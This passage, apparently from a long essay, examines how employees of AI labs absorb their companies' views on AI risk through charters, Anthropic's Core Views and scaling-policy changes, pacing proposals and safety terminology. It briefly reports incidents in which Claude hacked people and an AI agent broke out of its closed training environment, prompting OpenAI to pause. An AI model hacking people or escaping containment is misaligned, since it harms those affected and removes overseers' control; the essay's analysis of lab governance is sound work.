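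Months after joining, Vendrov still privately thought the company was going wrong, though he often kept quiet about it. If a visitor had interviewed the staff that winter, Vendrov might have sounded like everyone else.

### OpenAI's Charter, chants and Slack channels

OpenAI once tied its house view to pay. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at its offices for a profile that MIT Technology Review published in 2020. OpenAI's central text was then its Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, and Greg Brockman recited lines from it over lunch. Pay depended on job level, and the level descriptions required staff to understand and internalize the Charter. The most senior people had to uphold it and hold others accountable for doing the same. A manager can check whether someone applies the Charter to a project but can't easily check whether they believe it, so the scheme rewarded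 fluency at least as much as conviction. Dario Amodei was OpenAI's research director when Hao visited, so he knew this system before he co-founded Anthropic.

OpenAI also developed rituals. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in the Atlantic in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had led employees at a holiday party in chanting "Feel the AGI". The phrase was so popular that staff had made a Slack emoji for it. At a gathering of the company's leaders, Sutskever burned a wooden effigy that represented an AI at odds with human aims. A chant like this makes a slogan familiar and shows newcomers that they can talk about AGI with fervor without embarrassing anyone. It is weak evidence of what staff believe, because people join in a chant at a party for many reasons.

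Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI for about a year from May 2024, described a more practical company in a July 2025 blog post. During that year OpenAI grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000. Staff communicated almost entirely through Slack, where Altman, Brockman and other leaders regularly joined in. Ideas came from the bottom up, and when French-Owen asked about the plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. He found that people took safety more seriously than outsiders assumed, but focused more on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons than on theoretical ones such as AI that seeks power. French-Owen helped build a coding product, so he may have seen less of the researchers who worried about long-term dangers. A recruit who picked up OpenAI's view of AI risk from colleagues at that time would have learned something different from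 what Hao heard in the days of the Charter.

An executive can take up an organization's terms before starting the job. In July 2025, a month before Fidji Simo became OpenAI's chief executive of applications, she wrote in a memo to staff that AI could empower everyone or could concentrate wealth and power in a few hands, depending on choices people were making now. Preventing a concentration of power is a long-standing theme at OpenAI and appears in its Charter. Simo had been on OpenAI's board for over a year, so she had plenty of time to absorb the theme. She may equally have agreed with it all along, and OpenAI may have hired her partly for that reason.

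### Meta and the less documented organizations

Some AI developers have no house view for newcomers to absorb. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta, felt no shared mission there. Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who had worked on Meta's Llama models, wrote in an essay to colleagues as he left in 2025 that it would be hard to find anyone who truly believed in the company's AI mission, and that most people were not even sure what it was. Yet Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced in January 2024 that the company aimed to build general intelligence and share it openly. If Saxe and Blankevoort are right, staff don't adopt a mission just because the chief executive announces it; they must also hear it in interviews, at lunch and in arguments about what to build next. However, each man was describing only his own part of a very large company, and disappointment may have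 influenced what he wrote.

First-hand accounts of joining Google DeepMind or safety organizations are scarce. Vendrov's memoir may be a better guide to safety organizations than to today's Anthropic, because many of them are about as small as Anthropic was in 2022 and recruit from the same community that supplied most of Anthropic's early staff. In a group that small, much of the staff would notice one person's awkward pause at lunch. But safety organizations rarely have valuable stock to offer, so their recruits have less financial incentive to join or to agree with the house view.

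### Asking Claude instead of a colleague

Newcomers usually learn an organization's unwritten rules by asking the people around them, but that may be changing at Anthropic. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that questions once put to colleagues now went to Claude first. Some employees reported fewer opportunities for mentorship and collaboration as a result, and one found it sad to "need" colleagues less. The study covered staff in general and dealt largely with coding, so it doesn't show whether newcomers ask Claude about the dangers of AI.

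The company's larger study of its workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), does not settle the matter either. It concentrates on hiring, output and the limits of human attention, and none of its key findings concerns whom newcomers ask for help. It does report that junior jobs make up a smaller share of technical hiring than before, and that hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Recruits may therefore arrive with more settled opinions than Vendrov's generation did. Staff also still talk to each other. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same research that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

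If newcomers took their doubts about strategy to Claude, they could ask naive or skeptical questions without an awkward pause and request the best arguments against the company's position. But the answers would come from a model that the company itself trains, and their colleagues would never hear the questions. When Vendrov's teammate spoke up at lunch, everyone at the table learned that not all of them had come because of x-risk. If he had confided in a chatbot instead, the others could have gone on assuming that they all agreed.

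### The case for leaders who argue openly

Amodei defends his approach as an alternative to what he calls "corpo speak", the defensive communication that companies often need in public. He told the podcast that he wants a reputation for telling the company the truth and acknowledging problems. This approach has considerable merit, because staff can question a specific claim, such as a 20 to 30 percent chance of disaster, more easily than a statement that safety is the top priority. They can ask where the figure came from and why it isn't 5 or 60. Amodei also takes questions, and his Slack channel lets staff answer him in writing. If leaders are franker inside the company than outside it, staff may end up closer to the house view partly because they are better informed than the public.

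Amodei has argued in this way with outsiders too. In October 2026 he wrote a long public reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed to conflict with its stated concern for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei thanked Calvin and agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of the matters better, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked people. He defended the weakened scaling policy as necessary flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money. Mowshowitz disagreed with parts of the reply but called it "amazingly great" that Amodei had responded at such length.

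Calvin, however, does not work for Amodei. Employees who challenge Amodei on Slack are disagreeing with the head of their company in front of colleagues. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares his style to the "radical transparency" that Ray Dalio promoted at the investment firm Bridgewater, and notes critics' worry that such bluntness can make employees more guarded. Amodei also says he can be unfiltered because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts, so the company has already screened the audience for his arguments. Candor is also persuasive, because staff who hear their chief executive admit mistakes have good reason to trust him on other subjects, including any on which he is wrong.

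Leaders' talks have not produced uniform agreement. In November 2026 Axios spoke to more than two dozen anonymous sources about disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Wright's summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026), some researchers were confident that humanity would always be able to control AI, while others wanted all training of new models to stop. Rank-and-file staff were beginning to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning the race. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had quit over safety in September, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public.

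It is harder to tell whether replies from staff ever change the house view. Vendrov found Anthropic's leaders very responsive to criticism, but he gives no example of a criticism that changed the strategy. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei admitted that the company had made mistakes in carrying out its plans, but he conceded nothing about the race to the top.

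## Published strategy statements as templates for staff thinking

Amodei's talks and Slack posts are meant for Anthropic's staff. A published strategy statement also reaches applicants before their first interview, and employees can return to it when a friend or reporter asks what their company is doing. Its writers decide, for everyone who later reasons from it, what the question is, what the possible answers are, and which premises need an argument. They also supply sentences that staff can repeat to outsiders without checking with the communications team.

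Some of these sentences are reused for years. The Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Jack Clark (2018), who then worked at OpenAI, used the same words in written testimony to Congress that month. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated the mission and added five principles, each with a short definition. OpenAI's public policy agenda, published that June (OpenAI, 2026), copied the first three definitions almost letter for letter, except that "pursue their dreams" became "pursue their dream". Copying of this kind is ordinary office practice, so it shows which text the staff worked from but almost nothing about what they believe.

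The choice of question and premises is harder to spot, and finding it means reading a whole document slowly.

### *Core Views*, premise by premise

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains at length why the company exists. It argues that AI is improving fast, that nobody knows how to make very powerful systems safe, and that the research needed to find out requires the largest models. It concludes that an organization that puts safety first has to build such models itself.

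| Premise | Kind | Support that Anthropic gives | Alternatives it omits or barely discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably keep improving fast as developers use more computing power | Empirical | Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power | Few; it admits that progress might stall |
| Nobody knows how to make very powerful AI reliably safe | Empirical | Failures in existing models; a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves | Few; it allows that safety may turn out to be easy |
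| Rapid progress may set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy AI | Empirical | Mostly common sense | That one more well-funded lab might speed up the race |
| Much of the important safety research needs frontier models | Mostly empirical | Four reasons, discussed below | Deep access to another organization's models |
| A safety-minded organization should build those models itself | Strategic | Follows largely from the previous premise | A publicly funded institute; campaigning for a slowdown straight away |
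| Research should cover easy, intermediate and hard versions of the safety problem | Strategic | Nobody knows which version is real | Scenarios that differ in how fast people build AI |

To support the premise about progress, Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 took about 250 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and that the next five years might bring a further thousandfold increase. In a footnote, it made the modest claim that publicly available facts supported a better than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. In the main text, it called its broader picture of rapid progress more likely than not, and added that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". The summary at the top omitted all of this and stated without qualification that AI "will have a very large impact". An employee who learned the position from the summary would have picked up the most confident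 version of it.

Events have favored the confident version of Anthropic's forecast. In July 2026 Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that AI was performing superhuman feats of software engineering and making breakthroughs in mathematics. A recruit who accepted the forecast in 2023 only because it came from Anthropic would have been right about the speed of progress.

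In the same footnote, Anthropic writes that the vast majority of internal disagreement on this point is about how to extrapolate from one jump in capability to the next. A newcomer who reads this learns where colleagues disagree, and may conclude that the other premises are settled.

The claim that safety research needs frontier models matters most to the strategy, because people who accepted only the other empirical premises could have founded a think tank instead of a company that builds frontier models. Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how the methods behave as models grow. And if large models are dangerous, researchers will need large models to prove it. These are good reasons for some kinds of research. But Anthropic's list of projects also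 includes work that doesn't need a company at the frontier, such as reverse-engineering small language models and deliberately training deceptive tendencies into models too weak to do harm.

In another footnote, Anthropic explains that it has to develop models internally because ordinary customer access to someone else's model is not enough for this research. The footnote doesn't mention intermediate arrangements, such as outside researchers working inside another lab. In 2026 Amodei himself called on AI companies to take in embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Few labs would have offered that in 2023, so the omission was understandable. But staff who learned the argument in its 2023 form had little reason to ask whether such access could replace building a frontier model.

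Anthropic then sorts futures by how hard it is to make AI safe. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible but enough focused work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more capable than people, and nobody should build it. Anthropic has a useful job in each: it helps deliver benefits, finds and spreads safe training methods, or warns of the danger. Anthropic describes no scenario in which safety is achievable but takes longer than competition allows, and in which its own success adds to that competition. It does warn against safety research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, and it says that a near-pessimistic world might call for "halting AI progress in the meantime". But the halt would be a response to later evidence. For now, Anthropic says it might prefer slower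 progress but has to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". On this framing, the speed of AI development is something Anthropic prepares for, not something it influences.

Readers outside the company noticed other gaps. In public notes, Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, called the essay "awfully unpersuasive". He objected that Anthropic did not discuss the incentives of its founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up, and did not explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's account of the race to the top addresses the second objection. Employees could have raised either objection in 2023, and some may have done so privately, but people who have just spent a week learning an essay's answers are less likely to notice the questions it leaves out.

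### The questions that OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask

OpenAI's Charter also calls for being at the frontier, but for a different reason. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge" to influence how AGI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, and it gives no further argument. In 2023, an employee of either company could have explained why their employer had to build the most advanced AI, citing influence at OpenAI or research at the other company.

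The Charter, however, gave staff an option that is absent from *Core Views*. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. An employee who suggested giving up the race under these conditions would therefore be citing official policy.

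Altman's 2026 principles have no such clause. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer and doesn't involve giving up the lead. Altman also asks a different question, which is whether power in the future will be held by a handful of companies that control superintelligence or by people in general. Almost everyone would choose people in general, and that choice supports OpenAI's business of putting capable AI in as many hands as possible. A reader who starts from these two answers may not think of others, such as control by elected governments, or a world in which nobody builds superintelligence for a long time.

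Altman also tells staff how to interpret an episode that most of them were not there for. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 because it was unsure of the effects. Altman calls that worry "misplaced" in retrospect and credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt. GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake given what OpenAI knew at the time, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that buying insurance was a mistake. Staff who learn about the episode together with Altman's conclusion are less likely to ask whether the caution was reasonable at the time.

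Staff can also use a published text to challenge the people who run the company, since it gives them more than their own opinion to cite. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei, while still at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause about assisting a rival at the top. Altman agreed. As a deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, and he recalled thinking that 80% of the Charter had been betrayed. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud.

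Anthropic's *Core Views* states that the company should always act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites *Core Views* as a commitment of this kind and argues that potential recruits should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier lab.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, is more than a hundred pages long. It divides the risks into misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems with no single one at fault. It concentrates on the first two. It also lists its main assumptions and argues for each: current methods will continue to drive progress, AI will not stop at human ability, the timing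 is uncertain, AI may speed up AI research, and capabilities will improve without large sudden jumps.

An employee who doubts one of these assumptions can name it and work out what depends on it. If capabilities did jump suddenly, tests on today's models would give much less warning about later ones. The paper leaves more room for disagreement in this respect than OpenAI's Charter, but it addresses a narrower question. It largely sets aside structural risks, which would include competition between labs, and it doesn't address whether Google DeepMind should be building AGI at all. Researchers who learn the field from it will get far more practice debating how to build AGI safely than whether to build it. So few employees have described what they read when they joined that the paper's influence on thinking inside Google DeepMind is unknown.

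### The end of the pause commitment

If staff take their views from a text, a change in the text should change their views. Anthropic made such a change in 2026, which PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Core Views* had promised that the company would publicly commit to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Six months after *Core Views*, Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy, which PC Gamer quotes. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outran the safety procedures.

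Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 without that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to maintain its current protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It had also committed to protecting more capable future models with security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing them, but now only recommends such security. Anthropic added a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some models that only its staff use. Version 3.4, from July, has the same main sections.

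Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund report another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Under the old rules, Anthropic could have had to adopt very costly safeguards or pause if it declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also wrote that sufficient regulation did not look likely.

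The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the pause was binding.

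Williams and Freund still see a drawback to dropping the promise to pause. Breaking such a promise in public attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while publishing a report that concedes high risk and then carrying on will attract much less. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises, and they argue that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation than it has. But they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the change less kindly, saying that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first.

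The collective action problem was already familiar by 2026. OpenAI's Charter had warned of a competitive race in 2018, and Anthropic's *Core Views* had also warned of one. Since then, Anthropic had learned how much effort its existing protections took and how little regulation to expect. An employee persuaded by those facts would probably have changed their mind over months or years, as the facts came in. An employee who defended a unilateral pause in early February and explained in March why it could never have worked was more likely following the policy.

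There is little public evidence about individuals. Amodei has defended both versions. Karnofsky argued for commitments of this type in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, before he joined Anthropic. About a year after joining, he led the revision that removed the pause, so he can hardly have just absorbed the new policy. He may have changed his mind because the regulation that would have bound everyone had not come. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended the original policy in an October 2023 post titled "RSPs are pauses done right". No published survey shows how many of the staff who agreed with him in 2023 accepted the new policy, or whether those who accepted it also came to believe the argument for it.

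Someone who defended the old policy can also change position without admitting it. Karnofsky describes the pause as an "implied" commitment, while some critics argue that it was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. An employee who once told friends that the company would stop if it had to can decide that the promise was always conditional. The footnote supports this reading, even if the employee had never thought about it.

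People who changed their minds did not necessarily give in to pressure. Williams and Freund's first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative", but it became more positive as they studied the policy. They write for an outside organization and had no obvious reason to please Anthropic. Employees could have changed their minds for the same reasons. However, Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, so they had less to give up than someone who had taken a job there because of its promise to pause.

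### From pausing to pacing

On November 30, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. In an essay published that day, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing of the frontier, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, by which he means AI developing its own successors without people taking part or understanding the process. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), the speed limit would begin as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days on its own models.

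In under four years, Anthropic has given its staff three ways to think about the speed of AI progress. It presented rapid progress in 2023 as something to prepare for, in February 2026 as a collective problem that one company could not solve by stopping, and by November as something to limit, beginning with its own models. These positions are compatible, since a six-week delay sets a leading company back far less than an open-ended pause, and the proposed law would bind its rivals too. But employees who had learned in February to explain why slowing down alone was pointless needed a different explanation by the end of the year.

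Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development. He explains why in a single sentence, saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Most of the essay is about how to slow down. Staff who start from the essay are likely to argue over whether the wait should be 14 days or 90, and spend less time on whether companies should be building such systems at all.

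Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They ask how much smarter than people AI should become, and consider the answer through commercial, national and human "lenses". Under the commercial lens, they list the benefits of competition. OpenAI worried in its 2018 Charter about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Altman and Brockman still share that worry, and want shared rules partly so that cautious labs do not fall behind. According to Constantin, they say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its closed training environment, and that the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

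They also restored an option that Altman had left out in April, writing that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. An employee can now say the same in public without contradicting the company. The post does not set a first limit, though, so it is less clear when the company would act on this preference. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

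OpenAI had also raised the idea of a limit earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which suggested that the most advanced labs might at some point agree to restrict how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The new post favors a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed using perplexity about a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If labs adopt this measure, their staff will probably start to discuss danger in terms of perplexity scores, whether or not those scores track what makes a model dangerous.

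### Whether staff follow the text or write it

Employees may agree with a strategy statement because they helped write it. OpenAI says its Charter includes feedback from many people inside and outside the organization. Anthropic's *Core Views* describes what "most of us" had come to believe since 2019, as AI overcame one supposed barrier after another. The people who were there at the time probably held these views before the document existed. That cannot be true of the thousands who have joined since, although some will have applied because they read the document and agreed with it.

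The pacing proposals could have begun with either lab leaders or their staff. The employees' statement, which Stan reported on July 28, 2026, asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Amodei's two essays, both called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came later, but he had signed the statement, as had four of his co-founders and two of OpenAI's most senior researchers. The phrase could have started with any of them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on September 12. Staff and leaders had also watched the same models improve, which could have changed their minds separately.

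Recruits may also repeat a company's ideas back to it. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz worries that candidates will cite the practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, and that other companies will then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Anthropic's leaders could make a similar mistake if applicants quote the company's essays in interviews and the leaders take this as independent support for their strategy.

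The drafts of these documents would be the best evidence of who influenced whom. If researchers objected to a passage in version 3.0 and the next draft changed it, staff shaped the policy. If a few leaders wrote the text and it hardly changed, something other than staff influence on the text must explain why everyone else later agreed with it.

Repeated anonymous surveys would also help. Suppose that 40% of Anthropic's researchers favored a unilateral pause commitment in January 2026 and 25% did in March, while the share at other labs fell from 38% to 35%. News that reached all the labs might explain about 3 points of Anthropic's 15-point drop, and something at Anthropic would have to explain the other 12. If earlier surveys showed that the share at Anthropic had been falling since the previous autumn, the policy probably followed a change in staff opinion. If the share had been steady for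 a year and then fell within weeks of February 24, staff probably changed their views in response to the policy, though they may have done so because they found its arguments convincing. To check this, researchers could give the same arguments to employees of other labs, without naming Anthropic, and see how many changed their minds.

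## Safety vocabulary and its effect on thinking

New staff may forget most of a strategy statement and still pick up its terms. A recruit who says "Critical Capability Level" in a meeting doesn't have to argue for the ideas behind the phrase, and may not notice them. Nobody has published a study of how such words affect thinking inside an AI lab. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear strategists, one technology company's email, online forums and a series of experiments on metaphor.

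### Six terms and their assumptions

Anthropic's "race to the top" reverses the phrase "race to the bottom", in which competitors cut their standards to win. The company's first responsible scaling policy, in 2023, introduced the term "AI Safety Level" (ASL), borrowing the idea from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. At first, ASLs were grades for both models and their protections. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the ASL Standards were sets of technical and operational measures. Dario Amodei defined "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as an alternative to "AGI", a term he found imprecise and overhyped.

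OpenAI adopted the term "preparedness" in 2023 for its work on the worst risks. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) also credited "iterative deployment" with improving the company's safety procedures. Google DeepMind introduced "Critical Capability Levels" in May 2024 in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

| Term | Meaning | What it presupposes | What it makes hard to say |
|---|---|---|---|
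| Race to the top (Anthropic) | Leading commercially in order to raise safety standards across the industry | Rivals copy good practices more than they speed up to compete | That the leader is making the race faster |
| AI Safety Level (Anthropic) | A set of safeguards for models with a given level of dangerous capability | Danger comes in steps, and each step has an adequate safeguard | That no safeguard would be enough |
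| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies | People can discuss what AI is able to do separately from who controls it | That nobody may be in control of it |
| Preparedness (OpenAI) | Tracking, evaluating, forecasting and protecting against catastrophic risks from more powerful models | The capabilities are coming, and a lab can be ready for them | That the lab could decline to create them |
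| Iterative deployment (OpenAI) | Releasing successive models so that society can adapt | Each step is small, and people can correct mistakes in time | That a single release could do irreversible harm |
| Critical Capability Level (Google DeepMind) | A level of capability at which a model may pose severe risks | Tests can detect the level in time | That the danger comes from competition between labs |

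The last two columns are interpretation, and "hard to say" doesn't mean impossible to say. Amodei can admit that a leading lab speeds up the field, but he has to add this as a qualification because the phrase "race to the top" doesn't imply it. "Preparedness" has a similar bias, because people usually prepare for things that nobody chose to make, such as storms, while OpenAI chooses to make its models.

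The same word can also mean different things at different labs. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "Critical" is the higher of two thresholds. A model at the lower one, "High", could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a model at "Critical" could introduce unprecedented new ones. Google DeepMind, by contrast, applies the word "critical" to all of its Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's "Tracked Categories" are areas of risk, such as biology and chemistry, but the "Tracked Capability Levels" that Google DeepMind (2025) added to its framework in an April 2026 update are levels of ability. A researcher who moves between the two labs has to relearn these terms.

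### One question in three vocabularies

Suppose a researcher at each lab wants to ask, "Should we train this model at all?"

At Anthropic in 2025, the natural way to ask whether to train a new model was "Which ASL Standard will the model need, and will we have it in time?" The answer could be "no", because Anthropic's pledge not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards was still in force. But the wording favored "not yet", because each refusal came with a condition for reversing it. In the language of the race to the top, the question becomes "Can we still set the industry's standards if we don't train it?" That wording favors training, since a lab that falls behind has less influence.

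An OpenAI researcher would ask whether the model will reach High or Critical capability. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, according to the company's post, quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). These rules therefore apply to training only at the Critical threshold, and even there they cover how to train the model safely. Someone who thinks in terms of iterative deployment would ask whether the model is too big a step from the last one. If it is, they would probably suggest a smaller step or a slower release.

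At Google DeepMind, the question of whether to build something becomes one about how to build it: "Will the model reach a Critical Capability Level, and which protections would it then need?" This wording favors going ahead and testing along the way. It doesn't justify carelessness, since the company says it also applies protections before a model reaches a threshold.

Thresholds also affect when a lab assesses risk, because it usually needs a model before it can measure one. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. Astra already existed in some form by then, so it was too late to ask whether to train it at all.

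Critics of the labs also use words that favor an answer. Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project asks how long the world can delay such a model. A colleague who thought the model would be harmless, or would cure diseases, would have to challenge the question before answering it. The plain version of the question allows all these answers, as well as considerations that none of the vocabularies cover, such as whether the public has agreed to the risk.

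### Terms that outsiders can check

Staff can defend using these terms because plain language is often too vague to hold anyone to. A promise to "take safety seriously" commits a company to almost nothing. But when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical label for Astra, anyone who knew the framework could ask which safeguards the company had in place during development and whether they were sufficient.

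Shared terms also make companies easier to compare. METR, which evaluates AI models, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and twelve developers had published one by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Critics noticed when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026 partly because the commitment was in writing.

This defense works better for some terms than for others. The ASLs, OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, and the Critical Capability Levels all have written definitions, but the companies largely decide whether a model has reached a threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the 2026 version, welcomes several of the changes but notes that the company still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently" minimize risk, and Anthropic's had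 to keep it "acceptable". Both words leave the companies a good deal of discretion.

"Race to the top" and "iterative deployment" have no defined threshold. Any leading company can say it is raising standards, and any series of releases is iterative. A critic can dispute either claim but can't point to a definition the company has failed to meet. These two terms also contribute most to the case for building and releasing the next model, so defending the vocabulary as precise works poorly for the terms that matter most.

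### Speaking like a member

Safety vocabulary could signal that a newcomer belongs, direct their attention, or change what they believe. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before.

Carol Cohn, a college teacher, tested the claim about belonging on herself and described the results in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). She attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984, then spent a year among the strategists at a university center, attending lectures, interviewing students at different stages of their training, and learning the field's language. At one point she asked her questions in ordinary English to see whether a well-informed person could do so and still have a serious conversation. However complex her questions were, the men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded. When she switched to phrases like "escalation dominance", they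 gave her long, detailed answers.

Her account describes one person at one center, but a much larger study also connects language with acceptance. Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, analyzed 10.24 million internal emails from 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology company, sent between 2009 and 2014. Software counted words in 64 categories, including pronouns, negations and swearing. For each month, the researchers compared the mix of categories in the emails a person sent (O) with the mix in the emails that person received (I). They measured the gap with a statistic called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

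JS = ½ Σ O log₂(O/M) + ½ Σ I log₂(I/M)

M is the average of the two mixes, and the sums run over all the categories. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they share no categories. The researchers defined a person's cultural fit as −log(JS), which rises as the person writes more like their colleagues. If there were only two categories, and colleagues used both equally while a newcomer used them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.15. If the newcomer shifted to 60% and 40%, it would fall to about 0.007.

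New employees adapted quickly, and the average newcomer reached the company's average fit by the end of the first year. Employees with high fit had a 48% chance of becoming managers within three years, compared with about 32% for those with median fit and 18% for those with low fit. Low-fit employees had a 46% chance of the company asking them to leave within three years, four times the figure for those with median fit. (High and low here mean the 95th and 5th percentiles.)

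People the company eventually asked to leave had not adapted their language early on, and it later grew even less like their colleagues'. Those who eventually quit had at first adapted as fast as those who stayed, but about halfway through their time at the company they began to write less like their colleagues. Newcomers whose language fit poorly at first but who adapted quickly were less likely to be asked to leave than those whose language fit well at first but who didn't adapt.

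These results don't show that writing like one's colleagues causes promotion. A capable, sociable employee might both write like colleagues and get promoted, and the data come from a single company. More importantly for AI labs, Srivastava and colleagues measured style instead of subject matter, so that two people working on the same problem would not seem culturally alike just because they used the same technical words. Swearing was the most important category. The study shows that fitting in is visible in everyday language, but not that a term like "ASL" marks its user as an insider. The researchers also point out that some people hide their real beliefs behind a facade.

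*Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey of the field, describes a 2011 study by Nguyen and Rosé of an online breast cancer forum, where long-time members used the forum's own jargon and a very informal style. In 2013, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues studied two online communities of beer reviewers whose language kept changing. New members at first adopted the community's current language, but later stopped keeping up with its changes. When they stopped depended on how long they ended up staying in the community.

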